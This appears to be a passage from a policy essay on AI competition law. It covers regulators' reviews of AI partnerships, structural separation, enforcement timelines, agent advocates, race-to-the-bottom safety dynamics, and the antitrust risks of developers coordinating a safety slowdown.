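The CMA's other reviews of partnerships mostly ended in the same way. It accepted that Microsoft had no material influence over the French developer Mistral, according to the law firm Weil, and reached a similar conclusion about Google's influence over Anthropic. Amazon's partnership with Anthropic didn't qualify for review because Anthropic's British business was too small. The European Commission dropped its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024 because Microsoft hadn't acquired the lasting control that EU merger law requires for a review.

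Malloch, Green and Rudra, lawyers at Linklaters, describe the British and European reviews as ending in "unconditional clearance". That phrase makes the outcomes sound more reassuring than they were, because the authorities mostly decided that they couldn't review the partnerships and so didn't decide whether the partnerships were harmless.

A lower threshold would let authorities examine more of these deals. An investor that also supplies a developer's computing power may influence the developer's plans without controlling it. But OpenAI and Anthropic were able to challenge Google partly because of this money and computing power, so blocking the deals might have left fewer frontier developers. Merger review also can't undo what a company has built itself, such as Google's data centres.

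### Would separating the layers help?

Structural separation forbids a company from owning businesses at two layers of a market. Von Thun and Hanley recommend it where necessary to guarantee access to computing power. They also recommend breaking up existing concentrations. The best-known precedent is the 1984 break-up of AT&T, which separated its local telephone networks from its long-distance business. The new local companies had no long-distance service of their own to favour over MCI's.

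Suppose a cloud company has one spare unit of computing power. It can earn €2 by selling the unit to a rival assistant's developer, or €3 by using it to attract customers to its own assistant, so it will keep the unit. A cloud company without an assistant would sell the unit to the developer and earn the €2, and a regulator wouldn't have to check whether it was serving such developers more slowly.

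But separation could weaken competition between assistants. Gemini might be a weaker rival to ChatGPT without Google's search profits. Marciniak, though worried about concentration, accepts that integration can lower costs and produce a more coherent service. Courts have also been reluctant to order separation. An appeals court overturned the order to break up Microsoft, and Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome.

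Separation also doesn't add suppliers, so three independent cloud companies could still charge every developer too much. Separating models from assistants would give a model's developer more reason to sell its best model, since it would have no assistant to protect. But the developer could still keep that model for its own research.

### Regulators' timetables and model releases

The Commission's recent cases moved at very different speeds.

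| Case | Start | Order or decision | Deadline for compliance | Time from start to deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival assistants on WhatsApp | Meta announced its ban on 15 October 2025 | 9 June 2026 | Five working days | 8 months |
| Android features for rival assistants | The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 | 16 July 2026 | 1 August 2027 for most features, 2028 for several wake words | 18 to 30 months |
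| Google Search and Google Play | The Commission opened investigations on 25 March 2024 | 23 July 2026 | 60 days | 30 months |

The third case ended in a fine of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The European Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services, such as hotel and shopping results, in Google Search, and €430 million for restricting how app developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside Google Play (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The total is roughly one day's revenue for Google's parent company. The threat of further penalties, of up to 5% of worldwide turnover, probably matters more.

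That investigation began the month Anthropic released Claude 3 and ended after it released Claude Fable 5. If each model leads for four months, which is consistent with the OECD's findings, the lead changes about seven times in the 28 months between the start of such a case and the decision. A remedy designed for one model's advantage would probably arrive too late.

Platforms change much more slowly. Google Search, WhatsApp and Android were dominant before ChatGPT existed, so a remedy that takes 30 months can still be useful on these platforms. But a small assistant developer may not survive that long. PPC Land reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said of the WhatsApp case that "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted".

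Regulators sometimes choose a slower legal tool because it fits the case better. In December 2025 the Commission opened an ordinary antitrust case over whether Google gives its AI privileged access to publishers' and YouTube's content. Malloch and colleagues report that Ribera considered this "much more effective" than using the Digital Markets Act because it allowed a broader view of Google's conduct. The UK avoids some of this trade-off by letting the CMA write separate rules for each large company it designates. The CMA has already used that power to set rules for publishers' content in AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in Google Search.

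The €890 million decision may still affect AI. Google has proposed ways to apply the self-preferencing rule to AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search feature. If the Commission accepts such changes, they will limit some of Google's power to steer people who search but won't affect ChatGPT.

### Should antitrust protect democracy?

Suppose two developers of AI assistants want to merge. Each subscriber would save €1 a month, but the merged company would answer questions about politics for 60% of voters. Lawyers disagree about whether an antitrust authority should consider the effect on voters.

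Robert Pitofsky, a law professor who later led the US Federal Trade Commission, argued in *The Political Content of Antitrust* (1979) that antitrust should take political values into account, and that excluding them was "bad history, bad policy, and bad law". Congress had feared that concentrated economic power would produce antidemocratic pressure, and that a few people's private decisions would control everyone else's welfare. Pitofsky also warned that an economy run by a few giant companies would invite more government control, but he expected economic considerations to decide most cases.

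Robert Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) set out the opposing view that antitrust should pursue only consumer welfare. Judges can estimate how a merger affects prices and output, but they have no agreed way to weigh €1 a month against a healthier democracy. Vague political aims also make it easier for a government to punish companies it dislikes. This concern is serious with assistants because a government that could break up a developer for having too much influence could also threaten one whose assistant criticised it.

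American courts have largely followed the consumer-welfare view, under which they can consider quality, privacy and innovation as well as price. It would therefore cover many ways a dominant assistant might get worse, but it is much less useful when users are satisfied and one company influences what they all read.

Marciniak approaches the problem through human rights and concludes that competition enforcement is necessary but not sufficient. A company's decisions threaten rights most when people need its service, can't easily replace it, can't see how it decides, and have nobody to review its decisions. Free switching would make an assistant easier to replace, but users still wouldn't know why it refused a request or have a way to appeal.

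### Agents that work only for their users

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) want to change whom agents work for. They expect large platforms' agents to serve the platforms' interests while dealing with both sides of a transaction. A user who lets such an agent shop for her will check less for herself, and the agent will have enough information about her to influence her far more precisely than an advertisement could.

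One proposal is for "agent advocates", which would represent a user as a lawyer represents a client. An advocate would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. To book a taxi, it could deal directly with the taxi firm's agent. It could also browse a platform for the user and block the tracking and advertisements.

Kapoor and colleagues call for open standards and for regulation that stops platforms from shutting advocates out. They also want broad public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. Public access goes beyond the usual antitrust remedies because it would add suppliers instead of regulating the existing ones.

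Public computing power for agents could be expensive. The consultancy EY estimates that a complex task costs $1.20. At that rate, one task a day would cost $438 a year per user, or about $4.4 billion for 10 million users. Cheaper models, or models that run on people's phones, would lower the cost. The government would have to decide who got public computing power, which would give it a new kind of control over agents.

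Running an agent on one's own device doesn't guarantee its loyalty either. An open-weight model keeps whatever preferences its developer trained into it, although a user can replace it more easily than a platform's agent. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that advocates would still need some service to match buyers with sellers, and that service could also steer them. An agent that serves only its user will help a fraudster unless it has limits, which is one reason Kapoor and colleagues ask for common safety standards.

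### Can more competition make AI less safe?

A developer that fears losing its lead may release a model before finishing testing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that commercial pressure will produce such a race to the bottom, and cites *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this process.

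In their model, each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. Suppose one team has a skill of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.8, while another has a skill of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.6. Their scores are −0.2 and −0.1, so the less skilled team wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. The other team can win only by cutting its safety below 0.7. Adding teams can increase the danger, because the winner has more competitors to stay ahead of. In the model, finishing first is extremely valuable, which overstates the pressure to cut safety if several developers can share the market.

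Competition seems to affect safety policies. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying potentially dangerous work if it believed it lacked a significant lead, according to a newsletter from the law firm Cravath (2026). In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

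This is a weak argument against most of the access remedies. Letting 20 more assistants onto WhatsApp doesn't add a frontier developer, because most of them will use existing models. The argument is much stronger against forcing a frontier developer to hand over its trained parameters. More companies, including some with poor security, could then build on them, and nobody could take the parameters back if they turned out to be dangerous.

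Competition can also reward safety when customers bear the risk. A business will avoid an agent that deletes its files. Customers have less reason to avoid a model that helps strangers build weapons, so competition alone won't make developers prevent that. But relying on a single dominant developer would be no safer if it misused its models, because nobody else would have comparable models to check or resist it.

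### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Felstead lists several ways in which developers could cooperate on safety, and warns that the fear of antitrust action may deter them even when cooperation would be lawful. The legal risk depends on what they agree to do:

| Form of cooperation | Safety benefit | Main antitrust concern |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one another's models | Finds dangers that one developer's staff missed | Testers may learn rivals' product plans |
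| Reporting accidents to one another | Prevents the same mistake elsewhere | Reports may reveal commercial secrets |
| Setting common safety standards | Raises the minimum | Costly standards may exclude small companies |
| Pausing when a model crosses a danger threshold | Gives time to investigate | Competitors are agreeing to limit what they produce |

The pause is the riskiest because section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is a classic example. Good intentions alone aren't a defence. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that its members had to avoid competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that a group can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

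On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to cooperate in slowing down. He suggested that the US government issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that developers didn't need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

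Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, seeking an injunction and triple damages. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and so made subscriptions less valuable. They rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to one company slowing down alone or to companies asking the government for regulation.

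The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. A company can say that the industry should slow down without promising a rival to delay a model, and each company could have its own reasons for caution. Harm is also hard to show because the plaintiffs sued only six days after Amodei's essay. But if the companies did agree on release dates, the engineers' case would make the agreement very hard to defend on safety grounds.

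Even a weak case can discourage cooperation. If 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a court finds that a slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less for a year, the damages would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. A frontier developer could afford that, but it would also risk having to disclose internal documents and stop the joint work.

Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration dismissed AI companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that can lawfully discuss how fast to improve their models could also use those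 discussions to protect their lead, for instance by agreeing on rules that only they can afford to follow.

Most safety work may not need an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law gives companies more room to coordinate on safety than people in the debate suggest. Regulators could resolve some of the remaining doubt by issuing guidance, which Anthropic requested from the US government in 2024, according to Felstead. Felstead would also consider new legislation modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing.

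A waiver limited to test results and accident reports would be fairly easy to supervise, because developers could leave out prices, customers and release dates. But they can't coordinate a slowdown without discussing when to train or release models. If Congress wants a slowdown, it could set limits by law for every developer. The companies then wouldn't need a private agreement that their competitors and customers had no say in.
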